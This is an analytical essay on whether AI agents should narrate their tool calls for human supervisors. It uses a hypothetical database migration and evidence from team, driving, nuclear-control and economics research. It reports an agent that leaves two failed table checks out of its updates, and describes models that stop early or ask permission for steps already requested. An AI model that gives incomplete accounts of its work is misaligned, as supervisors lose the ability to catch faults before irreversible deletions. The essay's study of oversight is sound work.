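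The language-model assistant in the apartment test had a different fault. In the simulated trials, it wrote only about three messages per task, all about its own progress. If its partner asked for help finding a fork, it would later announce, "I found fork 323 in cabinet 132." It didn't mention things it had seen that its partner was looking for. Narration can have the same fault because it also covers only the agent's own work.

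### When the cost appears

Few researchers have studied this question directly. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 experiments on people working with AI and found only eight that were mainly about communication. Three used games, and the rest came from aviation, engineering and design, and space operations. The review recommends giving people information about what an AI is doing that helps them decide when to rely on it "without adding burden". That advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much information is a burden, and the reviewers did not formally grade the quality of the studies behind it.

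In these experiments, messages from an AI partner seem to lower performance when the person has to take their eyes or hands off an urgent task to deal with them, as in the cooking game and with the robot's extra reply. That loss is hardest to justify when the message describes something the person can already see. When the partner has information that the person lacks, or when a message hands over work, communication can improve performance overall. The direction of communication seems to matter less than these factors.

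Working in silence also depends on predicting what the partner will do. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which an update that made an AI more accurate could make the team perform worse, because people had learned when the old version tended to be wrong. Someone who has learned to interpret an agent's actions may have to relearn how when the model changes.

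So the second premise holds for some supervisors and not for others. A supervisor who is repairing another system during the migration is in much the same position as the cook, and a sentence every thirty seconds could do real harm. We can't tell from these experiments how much following the narration would burden a supervisor with nothing else to do, because everyone in them had a share of the work. The migration is unlike an open kitchen in both cases, so some messages would still be worth sending.

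Under GOMA's rule, the agent would send the warning about the invoices table and omit "Now copying table 17". But the rule only works if the agent can tell what would change the supervisor's mind. The agent in the migration attributed the two failed checks to a busy server and thought they weren't worth mentioning. An agent that makes that mistake in its narration could make it just as easily when choosing which messages to send.

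## What narrating costs the agent

The third premise is that required narration burdens the agent or the supervisor. The agent's burden includes the text and time each update takes, which are easy to calculate. It is harder to tell whether having to report also makes an agent worse at its job, a question psychologists have asked about people who talk while they work.

### Thinking aloud and explaining

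Psychologists who study problem-solving often ask people to think aloud, which would be of little use if talking changed how people thought. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) defend the method by distinguishing it from explaining. People who think aloud only say what is already on their minds. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 might mutter "carry the 2," "one forty four" and "seven twenty," which wouldn't help anyone else much. People who explain their thinking to a listener have to break complicated thoughts into a series of ideas, make clear what they are referring to, notice when they aren't making sense, and correct themselves.

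Ericsson and Simon report that thinking aloud, done properly, doesn't alter the sequence of people's thoughts, but explaining does. When people explain, they come up with thoughts they wouldn't otherwise have had, and they favor orderly methods that are easier to describe. This often changes their performance, mostly for the better. In a 1994 experiment, for example, students who had to explain material to themselves remembered and understood more of it than a control group.

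In 2011, Fox, Ericsson and Best published a meta-analysis of 94 studies. According to the 2019 review *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, they found that performance didn't change when people only had to voice their thoughts, but improved when people had to supply something more, such as an explanation. The review adds that the effect of thinking aloud may depend on the task. Other researchers have found that talking can make people worse at recognizing faces and at solving puzzles that require sudden insight.

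Narration is closer to explaining than to thinking aloud, because the agent writes it for a reader. A human engineer who had to write "I'm deleting the old copy because every table matches" might notice that one table doesn't. If agents are like people in this respect, required narration could make the database migration go better, which is the opposite of what the third premise implies. But a live task, unlike a multiplication problem, may change while the agent is narrating.

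### Drivers who describe the road

Some advanced drivers and emergency crews train by giving a running commentary on what they are doing, what they can see, what might happen and what they will do about it. An agent reports very similar things when it narrates.

*Producing a commentary slows concurrent hazard perception responses* (Young, Chapman and Crundall, 2014) measured how giving a live commentary affects people's responses to hazards. In the first experiment, people giving a commentary responded more slowly than silent people with no commentary training. A shorter, clipped style tested in the second experiment was no better, and both styles made people slower and less accurate than silence did. Eye tracking showed that speaking didn't delay people's first look at a hazard, so the delay apparently came after they had looked.

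In a later experiment, Young, Crundall and Chapman (2017, *Commentary driver training*) showed 48 drivers a half-hour film of a drive. Half heard an expert's commentary, and the rest watched without sound. Half of each group then gave their own commentary while watching two sets of road clips and pressing a key whenever they saw a hazard. The researchers told those who had heard the expert to use that commentary as a guide, and told the others only to keep saying what they could see, what might happen and what they would do.

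Drivers who followed the expert's example spotted fewer hazards and responded more slowly, even in the second set of clips, after some practice. Commentary without the expert's example did no measurable harm. The groups performed about equally well when everyone watched a third set in silence, so the harm came from speaking in the taught style and didn't last. With only 9 to 12 people in each group, the comparison could easily have missed a small effect of commentary without the example.

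The researchers had expected the looser commentary to take less effort because it had fewer rules about what to say and how. Young and colleagues also point to research on doing two things at once, in which interference depends on whether both tasks need the same limited capacity at the same moment. This may be why explaining helps students with puzzles but interferes with driving, since a driver can't pause the task to find the right words.

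### One stream of text

Narrating delays an AI agent's next action by about a second, whereas a driver's commentary takes attention from the road when the driver needs it. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its tool calls are made of tokens just as its sentences are. It therefore writes the sentence about call 100 either before or after the command. While it writes, it receives no new information about the database until the software passes it another result.

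Narration can still affect the work, because it stays in the prompt and may influence what the model writes next. Some of that influence is useful. Language models often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, and a model that produces no reasoning trace can do this only in its visible text.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* describes a fault that may be related. With thinking turned off, the model occasionally writes a tool call into its message as ordinary text. The turn completes normally but the call never runs, and the stray text can affect later turns. Anthropic's main advice is to leave thinking on. For developers who can't, it suggests an instruction that allows the model to write a brief sentence before using a tool. The instruction has other parts, so the sentence may not be what helps. Still, requiring complete silence might cause problems of its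 own for a model that can't think first.

Many current agents don't need narration for this purpose. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Much of what such a model narrates probably restates something it has already worked out.

In its guide to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic makes a distinction much like Ericsson and Simon's. A sample instruction allows the model terse shorthand between tool calls because "that's you thinking out loud," but requires complete sentences in the final summary, for a reader who saw none of the work. A supervisor who requires a readable sentence for each of 120 calls is asking for the more demanding kind of writing every time. Explaining often makes students more careful, but research on people can't show whether writing these sentences would do the same for an agent.

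The timing of an update also matters. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends a short update before the first tool call, since users notice how long they wait to see something. For some coding agents, OpenAI suggests requiring this update before the model does any reasoning. That is probably harmless if the update is "I'll start by listing the tables." But a model that wrote "I'm removing the old copy" before reasoning about call 100 would announce a decision before considering it, then have to reason with the announcement already in its prompt.

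Supervisors may want to know why the agent takes each step as well as what it does, but asking some models to explain their reasoning can cause problems. Anthropic warns that telling Claude Fable 5 to transcribe or explain its internal reasoning in a response can trigger a refusal, after which the software may pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Demanding the full reasoning behind every step could therefore leave a weaker agent working on the database. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic suggests instead asking for a short explanation of the answer or a summary of the actions.

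### Two minutes of the hour

If the agent writes one update per call, it writes 120 updates during the migration. At 50 tokens each, about twice the length of the sentence it wrote at call 100, they total 6,000 tokens. A model that writes 50 tokens a second needs two minutes of the hour to write them.

The agent also has to reread its updates. They stay in the prompt, so the model reads the first one 120 times, counting once more before its final message. It reads the second 119 times, and so on:

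tokens reread = 50 × (120 + 119 + … + 1) = 50 × 7,260 = 363,000

The rereading costs less than it seems to. When Claude Fable 5.1 rereads text that Anthropic has stored from an earlier request, the company charges $0.25 per million tokens, which is 2.5 percent of the normal input price. The rereading therefore costs about nine cents instead of $3.63. A developer whose software keeps editing earlier parts of the conversation pays closer to $3.63, because edits make the stored text unusable.

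The amount of rereading grows with the square of the number of updates. If the migration took ten hours and 1,200 calls, the agent would spend ten times as long writing updates but would reread about 36 million tokens of them, a hundred times as many. That rereading would cost only about $9 at the stored rate. Software often replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary, which would reduce the cost.

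The 120 updates take up only 6,000 tokens, or 0.6 percent of the million that Claude Opus 5 can hold in its prompt. OpenAI suggests cutting off any single tool result at 10,000 tokens for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, so all the updates together would take up less room than one long database result.

How the agent sends its updates may matter more than their length. A sentence sent with a tool call adds no pass through the agent's cycle. But if the agent uses a separate pass just to send each update through a messaging tool, it needs 120 more passes, which would add six minutes at three seconds each. Anthropic advises against using its messaging tool for routine narration, though mainly to keep it for messages the user needs to see word for word.

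Requiring a sentence for every call might also discourage an agent from making several calls at once. An agent could count the rows in ten tables with ten simultaneous calls and describe them all in one sentence. If the rule led it to make the calls one by one, most of the lost time would come from waiting for the database. This is a guess about how a model would interpret the rule, but the supervisor can avoid the problem by asking for one sentence per group of calls.

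### When a sentence ends the turn

Early stopping is potentially a much bigger problem. An agent that has to report writes more text, so it may have more chances to write a message without a tool call and end its turn by mistake.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* tells developers who are adapting older software to remove all instructions for the model to give an initial plan, status updates or preambles, which are short messages that accompany tool calls. It warns that such instructions can make the model "stop abruptly" before the work is done. On its own, this warning would be strong support for the third premise.

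But OpenAI qualifies the warning later in the same guide. It advised developers not to ask earlier Codex models for updates because the system generated them and instructions couldn't control them. From GPT-5.3-Codex onward, developers can ask for updates. OpenAI tuned that model to give an update every one to three steps, and at least one in every ten tool calls, which would be at least 12 during the migration. The warning seems to have been written for the older models and left in the newer guide.

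GPT-5.3-Codex labels each message as either commentary or a final answer, and it also depends on the software around it to preserve those labels when sending the conversation back. OpenAI introduced the labels to prevent early stopping and warns that losing them can cause "significant performance degradation." Asking for updates could therefore do damage in one product but not in another that runs the same model.

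Cursor, which makes a coding agent, reported that the agent's final code improved after the company removed all language about mid-turn messages from its instructions, according to a summary by the software company ZenML. Cursor made the change because Codex models couldn't communicate normally with users until the end of a turn. Users could still follow the work through reasoning summaries of one or two sentences.

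This account is second-hand, and the summary doesn't give the size of the improvement. Cursor had also been asking the models for something they couldn't do, so its experience supports removing impossible instructions more than it supports having agents work silently. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a similar problem, in which unclear or conflicting instructions can make GPT-6 Astra pause and block work early.

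Anthropic's models can stop early too. Claude Fable 5 tends to announce a command without running it, and Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes ends a turn on "Next, I'll …" or asks permission for a step the user has already requested. Part of Anthropic's remedy is to tell the model to check its last paragraph before ending a turn and to do the work immediately if that paragraph contains a plan or a promise.

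Much of the remedy's effect comes from its opening sentence, which says that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions. This doesn't suit a supervisor who is watching and wants the agent to ask. Anthropic notes that the remedy can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests, and suggests adding a list of specific actions to confirm if a product needs confirmations. In the migration, that list would include deleting the old copy.

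Anthropic describes early stopping as rare in Claude Fable 5 but gives no rate. Even a rare fault can matter when an agent has 120 opportunities to commit it. If each update has the same chance *p* of ending the turn by mistake, then

chance of at least one stop = 1 − (1 − *p*)^120

If *p* is one in a thousand, the migration has an 11 percent chance of stopping at least once. If it is one in a hundred, the chance is 70 percent. If the supervisor takes ten minutes to notice each stop and type "continue," the average delay is 1.2 minutes at the lower rate, less than the time spent writing the updates, and 12 minutes at the higher rate. With 12 updates instead of 120, the chance of at least one stop at the higher rate would be only 11 percent.

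These rates are invented. Agents also stop early when nobody has asked them to narrate, so only the additional stops count against narration. But a stop during a live task can cause errors as well as delay. If the agent halts after switching half the company's applications to the new server, new orders may go into two databases until someone notices.

In its newest guide, for GPT-6.2, OpenAI no longer tells developers to remove updates. It acknowledges that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, and it suggests instructing the model to carry out authorized steps instead of ending the turn on a plan. Developers can also give GPT-6.2 a tool for asking a question while it continues work that doesn't depend on the answer. The agent could then ask about the invoices table and keep copying other tables, but it would still have to wait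 for the answer before deleting anything.

### Talkative models and quiet ones

How much extra writing a narration requirement adds also depends on how much the model would narrate anyway. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 "narrates readily." It tends to announce what it is about to do, and it often writes longer messages during agent work than earlier models did. It also comments more on its own corrections. Developers can't reliably shorten its messages by lowering its effort setting, which controls how much it thinks, so they have to ask for brevity. A rule of one short sentence per call might make this model write less.

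By contrast, the newer Fable models often say little as they work. Anthropic finds that Claude Fable 5.1 becomes quieter at higher effort and over longer series of tool calls, so a supervisor may hear least during the most difficult work. Claude Fable 5.2 also sometimes writes few updates, and it may make its first tool call without saying what it is going to do. Anthropic advises developers to ask it for an opening line and regular updates. Requiring a model like this to narrate does add to the text it writes.

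A quiet agent may be following instructions written for an earlier model. Some earlier models gave so many updates that developers told them to save their findings for the final response. Anthropic recommends removing those instructions before asking for more updates.

Some Claude models before Fable could also be quiet. In 2025, Anthropic told developers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 might skip its summary after a tool call and go straight to the next action. A narration rule that suits one model can therefore be too strong or too weak for its successor. Anthropic tells developers to treat advice about a particular model as based on measurements of that model, and to test it before applying it to another.

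### How much the advice can prove

The guides from OpenAI and Anthropic are the most direct evidence here about narration by working agents, and both companies have good reason to find out why their models stop early. But the guides don't report success rates for the same tasks with and without required updates, so they can't show how much narration lowers success, or whether it does so at all in current models.

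The guides are also written from the point of view of a developer who wants the agent to finish. To that developer, an unnecessary stop is a fault, and an agent that works through all 120 calls without stopping is a success. The supervisor of the migration would prefer an agent that stopped at call 100, even though that run might be a failure on a simple measure of completed tasks.

On the third premise, this advice supports a warning about badly implemented narration more than an objection to narration in general. Two minutes and a few cents are a small addition to an hour's work on a customer database. Early stopping could do much more harm, but it depends on the model and the software, and OpenAI and Anthropic both offer ways to reduce it. If narration is a serious burden in a well-built system, it is probably a burden on the supervisor who has to read it.

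A company could test its own system by rehearsing the migration on a copy of the database, ten times with required updates and ten times without. If one update in a hundred ended the turn by mistake, the ten runs with updates would almost certainly include at least one such stop. If the rate were one in a thousand, the chance would be about 70 percent. The runs without updates would show how often the agent stops for other reasons.

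## What following the narration costs the supervisor

Nearly everyone in the team experiments had work of their own that a message could interrupt. A supervisor whose only job is to watch an agent has no other work to interrupt, so narration burdens them only if it takes time from a better way of watching, such as checking the action log, or if there is too much of it to read.

Many supervisors are somewhere in between. Someone who starts the database migration and then answers email has other work to interrupt, although email can usually wait. Someone who follows five migrations at once only watches, but can't read about one agent while reading about another. The team experiments are a fair guide for the person answering email, but research on control-room operators and others who oversee automation is more relevant for people whose work is to watch.

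### A car assistant that reports every five seconds

*What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) tested how updates affect people waiting for an agent to finish. Forty-five people from a car company sat in a mock-up car and gave an assistant spoken requests. One request was to navigate to a man who had emailed his address, and add a charging stop if the battery would fall below 10 percent. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers and their timing.

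One version of the assistant made a clicking sound, displayed "I am planning..." and stayed silent until it gave a full answer. The other announced a planned step or a result every five seconds, aloud and on a screen, and ended with a shorter summary. Three-step requests took 26 seconds and six-step requests took 45 seconds with either version. Each participant tried both versions, sometimes while parked and sometimes while using mouse clicks to keep a simulated car in its lane.

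On seven-point scales, people rated the version with updates about 1.2 points faster, although it took exactly as long, and trusted it about 0.3 points more. They also rated their task load about 4 points lower out of 100, whereas the researchers had expected updates to increase it. Most of the reduction came from lower frustration, while ratings of mental demand and time pressure didn't change significantly. The benefits were similar in both settings, except that the gain in perceived speed was largest for long requests in a parked car.

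These results are encouraging for narration, but they are all ratings. Kirmayr and colleagues didn't measure how well drivers stayed in their lane, so the updates could have worsened their driving without anyone knowing. Ratings can also miss added mental work, as they did in the experiment with the robot's extra reply.

The silent version also gave people most of the same information, but its final answer included details that the other version had spread over the wait. Some participants found this long answer harder to absorb. The study is therefore better evidence for delivering information in small pieces than for delivering more of it.

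Higher trust isn't clearly an advantage either. The assistant did the same work equally well in both versions, so the updates raised people's trust without making the assistant more reliable. The extra trust does little harm when someone is looking for a restaurant on the way to work. But a supervisor who trusts the migrating agent more because it writes regular updates may check its row counts less carefully.

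In interviews afterward, participants generally wanted plenty of detail at first and less once the assistant had proved reliable. One said, "With more trust, it can say less." They wanted the detail back when a request was new, ambiguous or risky. They considered email risky, but one participant was happy for the assistant to pick the faster McDonald's by itself. Many also wanted a way to mute the assistant.

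Given these preferences, a supervisor who knows the agent well would want little narration during the first 99 calls of the migration and more at call 100. But after hearing little from a reliable agent for 50 minutes, the supervisor may no longer be paying attention when the narration increases.

Kirmayr and colleagues doubt that their results extend to agents that run for many minutes, and they expect steady updates over that time to overwhelm people. They also warn that updates may interfere with the person's own task when both use the same channel, as might happen when a programmer is reading code while a coding agent writes messages.

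### Displays that show what automation is doing

Researchers who study automation call a system transparent if people can see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Narration is one way to make a system transparent, but most of the designs they have tested rely heavily on icons, colors and maps.

In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir reviewed 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent systems. Only two found that more transparency increased mental workload. In one, people's eyes rested on the display for longer. In the other, people rated the work as more demanding, which the researchers attributed to having to read extra text. The other experiments that reported on mental workload found no change or a reduction.

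The benefits depended on what people had to do. In six experiments, people judged an agent's proposals, such as a plan for defending a base with uncrewed vehicles. Transparency tended to help them accept good proposals and reject bad ones, and none of these experiments found that it added to their workload. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a more recent experiment with uncrewed vehicles, found that transparency also led to faster correct decisions and lower perceived workload. Telling people how confident the automation was did not improve their accuracy in that experiment.

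In five experiments in the review, people had to supervise a system and step in when necessary. The results were mostly favorable here too, with better performance and little or no extra mental work. In the other six, people only watched. Researchers rarely measured their performance because they had so little to do, and the review found no clear effect of transparency.

A supervisor following the migration spends 50 minutes just watching. At call 100, the supervisor has a proposal to judge if the software makes the agent wait for approval. The evidence that information helps is much stronger for that decision than for the 50 minutes of watching.

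The experiment whose result was attributed to extra reading is also one of the closest to narration. People supervised a simple robot and put it back on course when it strayed. The robot explained its actions in sentences such as "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left." A longer version added the predicted outcome, such as avoiding a collision. The longer sentences raised people's workload ratings without improving their performance or awareness of the situation.

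Text can also help. In two experiments with drones, people understood the situation better and had a lower workload when they were told what the drones could do. One message read, "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path." An operator who reads this knows what to do, whereas a supervisor who learns why a robot has just turned left usually doesn't need to do anything.

Understanding an explanation also takes time, even when people don't find it taxing. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 ship navigators with a system for avoiding collisions. Transparency improved their awareness without adding to their mental workload, but they needed longer to understand a display that included the system's reasoning.

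*Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, but also made people depend more on the automation. Like the higher trust in the car study, this dependence is useful when the automation is right and dangerous when it isn't.

### An agent in the control room

In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) report three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The first two dealt with automation for individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and protection systems. The researchers showed this automation's activity beside the relevant components on the crew's displays. They also provided separate displays for closer monitoring, and verbal reports.

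According to van de Merwe and colleagues' summary of the results, transparency made the work seem less complex, and operators responded faster to problems, detected more deviations from normal operation and completed more of their goals. In the second experiment, operators also reported better awareness when the verbal reports explained why equipment had failed as well as identifying it.

In the third experiment, an automated agent carried out the procedures for starting up the whole plant. The crew monitored it and intervened if something interrupted its work. Two extra displays showed which part of the procedure the agent was on, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts. An agent's narration contains very similar information.

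The displays didn't improve the operators' awareness, help them complete their goals, or change their mental workload. But operators who had the displays detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less. The reviewers suggest that people may have struggled to monitor the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant.

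Narration could do the same to the supervisor of a migration. Someone who reads every sentence may not feel any busier but may have less time to look at the action log, which records the two failed attempts to count the invoices.

The third experiment differed from the others in both the kind of automation and how the displays presented it, so we can't tell from it which difference was responsible. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about assuming that transparency helps with agents, but they don't conclude that it can't help.

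The design of the reports may make a large difference. In *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs*, Britt, Skjerve and colleagues (2002) also used licensed operators and a full-scale nuclear simulator, in which some of the automation malfunctioned. They compared an interface that reported the automation's activity in graphics and words with one that left operators to infer it. The reports had no clear effect in the first experiment, but the results suggested specific changes to the interface. In a second experiment, the reports clearly affected how well the operators and the automation performed together.

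### How many agents one person can follow

People who control several robots have a similar problem to a supervisor with several agents. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is roughly how long it can work well without attention. The less attention each robot needs, the more of them one person can run. They call this number the fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, relate it to how long a robot stays active and how long each interaction with it takes:

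fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

If a robot can work for ten minutes on instructions that take two minutes to give, its fan-out is five.

The same calculation works for narration. Suppose a supervisor takes six seconds to read each update, an unhurried pace for the 18 words the agent wrote at call 100. An agent that writes 120 updates an hour, or one every 30 seconds, then takes up 12 minutes of the supervisor's hour. The fan-out is 30 divided by 6, or five agents, whose updates take the whole hour to read.

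With ten updates an hour, each agent needs only one minute of reading and five agents need five minutes. The fan-out rises to 60, but nobody could really follow 60 agents this way. Six seconds is enough to read a sentence, but not to remember which database this agent is moving and what it was doing before. If remembering takes another ten seconds, five agents need far more attention:

| Updates per agent per hour | Five agents, reading only | Five agents, reading and remembering |
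|---|---|---|
| 120 | 60 minutes | 160 minutes |
| 10 | 5 minutes | 13 minutes |

At 16 seconds per update, a supervisor can't keep up with even two agents that describe every call, but could in principle follow 22 that each write ten updates an hour. The ten extra seconds are a guess, and the real figure probably varies a lot. A supervisor with one agent may need hardly any time to remember what it was doing, while a supervisor with five agents whose messages arrive in mixed order has to switch between them at almost every sentence.

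Experience with vehicles suggests that even 22 is optimistic. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification* (2017), a student thesis, cites an estimate by Cummings that one operator can manage about four or five highly automated uncrewed vehicles. Flying a vehicle is very different from moving a database, so this is only a rough guide.

Fan-out was designed for robots that need instructions, whereas the migrating agent needs nothing from its supervisor during the first 99 calls.

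The narration rule creates the demand for attention every 30 seconds. A supervisor who ignored the narration and checked only the deletion could leave the agent alone for 50 minutes. If the check took five minutes, including a look at the log and the row counts, five agents would need 25 minutes of attention in the hour.

Those checks could still collide. If each of the five deletions comes up at a random moment in the hour, the chance that at least two checks overlap is

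1 − (1 − 4 × 5/60)^5 = 87 percent

If the software holds each deletion until the supervisor approves it, an overlap only delays the work by a few minutes. If it doesn't, an agent may delete one old database while the supervisor is still checking another. Fan-out is an average over time, so this problem doesn't show up in it.

### One sentence in 120

Five agents that describe every call write 600 sentences an hour, and perhaps five of those sentences announce a permanent deletion. Even a supervisor who has time to read every sentence may miss one of these announcements.

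The National Academies say that people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and away from the center of their vision. The sentence at call 100 is rare, and after 99 routine ones it is probably unexpected. It is inconspicuous because it has the same length and typeface as the others. With five agents, it may also appear in a window the supervisor isn't looking at.

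Reliable agents make this harder. The National Academies describe what the researcher Mica Endsley calls the automation conundrum: as automation becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice critical information or be able to take over when necessary. A supervisor who has watched 30 migrations go well has learned not to worry about call 100.

According to *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, people perform best under a moderate workload. Those with too little to do become bored and less vigilant, and those with too much to do also make more errors. Narration could cause either problem, because sentences like "Now copying table 17" are dull to read from one agent and too many to read from five.

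A supervisor with 12 minutes can read 120 of the 600 sentences, so one who picked sentences at random would have a one-in-five chance of reading any particular warning. If each agent sent ten updates instead, the supervisor would have more than 14 seconds for each of the 50 updates.

People skip selectively, not at random. A supervisor could search the narration for words like "removing" and find every announced deletion in seconds. The search would catch the sentence at call 100 but not the uncounted invoices, which the agent never mentioned. People may also stop reading altogether, much as participants in the simulated apartment stopped paying attention to their assistant.

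The third premise therefore holds when the agent writes a sentence for every call and the supervisor has several agents or other urgent work. It is much weaker when the agent gives ten updates an hour, which take a minute to read. A supervisor with one agent and nothing else to do has time for 12 minutes of reading, and the greater risk is that the narration distracts them from the log and the database.

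A supervisor who gets fewer updates may still not read them carefully, because they will probably use the time saved for something else. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) describes a trend toward using the free time that autonomous robots create to manage more robots. The National Academies warn that automation encourages people to turn to other tasks, which makes them more likely to lose track of what the automation is doing. A supervisor who gets only ten updates an hour may be writing an email when the important one arrives. That update needs a way to get their attention, such as a sound or a request for approval that stops the deletion until someone answers.

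## How the purpose of oversight changes the value of a report

The fourth premise is that supervisors should not require what lowers performance. Requiring a sentence for every tool call probably does lower it when the supervisor has several agents or other urgent work. But a report that slows everyone down may still be worth having, depending on its purpose. In economics, team theory describes cases where everyone wants the same result, and a message is useful only if it leads to better decisions. In principal-agent theory, the person doing the work may want something else, so a report is also useful for what it reveals and deters.

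### Partners who want the same thing

Marschak (1955) called the team "a particularly simple form of organization" in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, and later developed the theory in a book with Roy Radner. The economist Theodore Groves points out that teams are simple because their members have no conflict of interest, so nobody needs an incentive to do the right thing. Members differ only in what they know and what they decide.

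According to Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, Marschak introduced the theory precisely to take account of what information costs. Before the work starts, the team chooses a rule for each member that links what this person will know to what this person will do. A message lets one member's decision depend on something that another member knows. It is worth

expected result with the message − expected result without it − cost of the message

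In the database migration that the two engineers share, copying the customers table takes between 20 and 40 minutes, and 30 on average. Without a message, the second engineer has to wait the full 40 minutes before switching the applications over. The message "Customers is done, you can switch" saves ten minutes on average, so it is well worth the minute it takes to write and read.

A rule agreed in advance can replace some messages. In Arrow's example, several managers each control one resource. A joint product needs equal amounts of every resource, and anything left over can earn a little elsewhere. If the managers knew each other's supplies, each would contribute an amount equal to the smallest supply. If they can't communicate, the best rule is for each to contribute everything up to a ceiling the team set beforehand, though they lose some output this way.

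Extra information can also be nearly worthless. Arrow and Radner's *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams* (1979) studies a team that runs many processes and has a resource manager with full information. In a large team, also giving that information to the managers of the individual processes adds almost no value.

The best support for the case against narration therefore comes from team theory. A report such as "Now copying table 17" doesn't change anyone's decision, so its value is negative. People aren't very good at applying this standard, though. In *Descriptive Aspects of Team Theory*, an experiment on how people design such systems, only 10 percent of participants recommended the optimal solution. Some of the others arranged for too little information, and some for too much.

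Even in a team, a report can be useful because it catches a mistake. The agent in the migration had the same goal as the supervisor but misjudged the two failed checks on the invoices table. A warning would have changed the supervisor's decision about the deletion, which is the kind of benefit that Marschak's theory includes.

### When the worker may want something else

In principal-agent theory, a principal delegates work to an agent, meaning anyone who acts for someone else. The standard result about monitoring comes from *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979), which illustrates it with a repairman. The owner of a machine can see how long it runs before breaking down, which depends partly on luck, but not how hard the repairman works on it. The repairman dislikes both effort and risk. In the paper's numerical example, the repairman puts in half as much effort as he would if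 the owner could observe it, and the machine runs for half as long on average.

Now let the owner learn one more thing, *y*, in addition to the running time, *x*. Holmstrom calls *y* uninformative about the repairman's effort, *a*, if the joint probability of *x* and *y* splits into two parts:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

Effort appears only in the second part, which doesn't contain *y*, so someone who knows the running time learns nothing more about effort from *y*. Holmstrom proves that a free signal can make both sides better off if and only if it is informative. An owner who learns which component failed, for instance, can pay the repairman more when the failure was outside his control. "Even the most casual supervision" has some value.

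A report can have this value even if it changes no decision during the work. The owner uses it afterward to judge the work, and the repairman works harder because he expects to be judged.

Holmstrom notes that the result doesn't show how much a signal is worth, which matters when the signal has a cost. In *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014) also say that the benefits are hard to quantify and compare with the costs. Holmstrom's proof also relies on a mathematical shortcut that considers only small changes in effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a condition for cases where the shortcut fails.

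Overseers can save effort by not watching all the time. Holmstrom suggests checking at random, or only when the outcome is bad. If checks are precise and the penalty can be high enough, even a tiny chance of being checked will keep the worker honest. Checking after a bad outcome works for a machine that someone can repair, but it won't bring back the invoices.

An AI agent has no wage to lose, and it doesn't dislike effort in the way Holmstrom's repairman does. A reporting rule could deter it only through its training or its response to being told that someone will check, and a company would have to test for this effect in each model. The other half of the theory applies whatever the agent is like, because a report that reveals careless work helps the supervisor decide whether to use the agent again.

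### A break-even test

A smoke alarm doesn't make a factory produce any more, and on nearly every day of its life it does nothing useful. A reporting rule can be worth having for the same reason. A simple test is to require a report when

p × d × L > cost to the agent and the reader

Here *p* is the chance of a serious fault, *d* is how much the report raises the chance of stopping it in time, and *L* is the loss if nobody stops it.

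The figures that follow are invented. Say that losing the invoices would cost $50,000 and that narration raises the chance of preventing the loss by 0.2. Reading all 120 sentences takes 12 minutes, which costs $20 if the supervisor's time is worth $100 an hour. The report breaks even at

p = 20 ÷ (0.2 × 50,000) = 0.2 percent

or one serious fault in 500 migrations. If narrating also makes the agent's work $20 worse, the cost is $40 and the threshold doubles to 0.4 percent. That would be a lot for an agent that spends two minutes and a few cents on writing, so most of the second $20 would have to come from mistaken stops or poorer work.

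At the lower threshold, a company that runs a thousand migrations spends $20,000 on reading reports. It can expect serious faults in two of them, and the reports prevent 0.4 of these faults on average, which saves $20,000. The reports have no benefit in the other 998 migrations.

This is why a score from a team experiment can't answer the question. The cooking game had 68 participants. If 68 migrations each had a 0.2 percent chance of a serious fault, there would be an 87 percent chance that none of them went wrong, in which case a comparison would show only the drawbacks of reporting. If "performance" means the result of an ordinary run, the fourth premise is false, because a supervisor can reasonably accept worse ordinary runs in exchange for fewer disasters.

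But a sentence for every call isn't justified just because it passes the test against silence. A supervisor should apply the test to each increase in reporting, comparing it with the next cheaper arrangement. Ten updates take a minute to read and cost about $1.70. If they gave a *d* of 0.15, they would be worth $15 at the same fault rate of 0.2 percent. The other 110 sentences would then add $5 of benefit and more than $18 of cost.

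The test also treats a 0.2 percent chance of losing $50,000 as equal to a certain loss of $100. That is reasonable for a large company that runs many migrations. A small company that might not survive the loss should require reports at a lower *p*.

### How often do agents go wrong?

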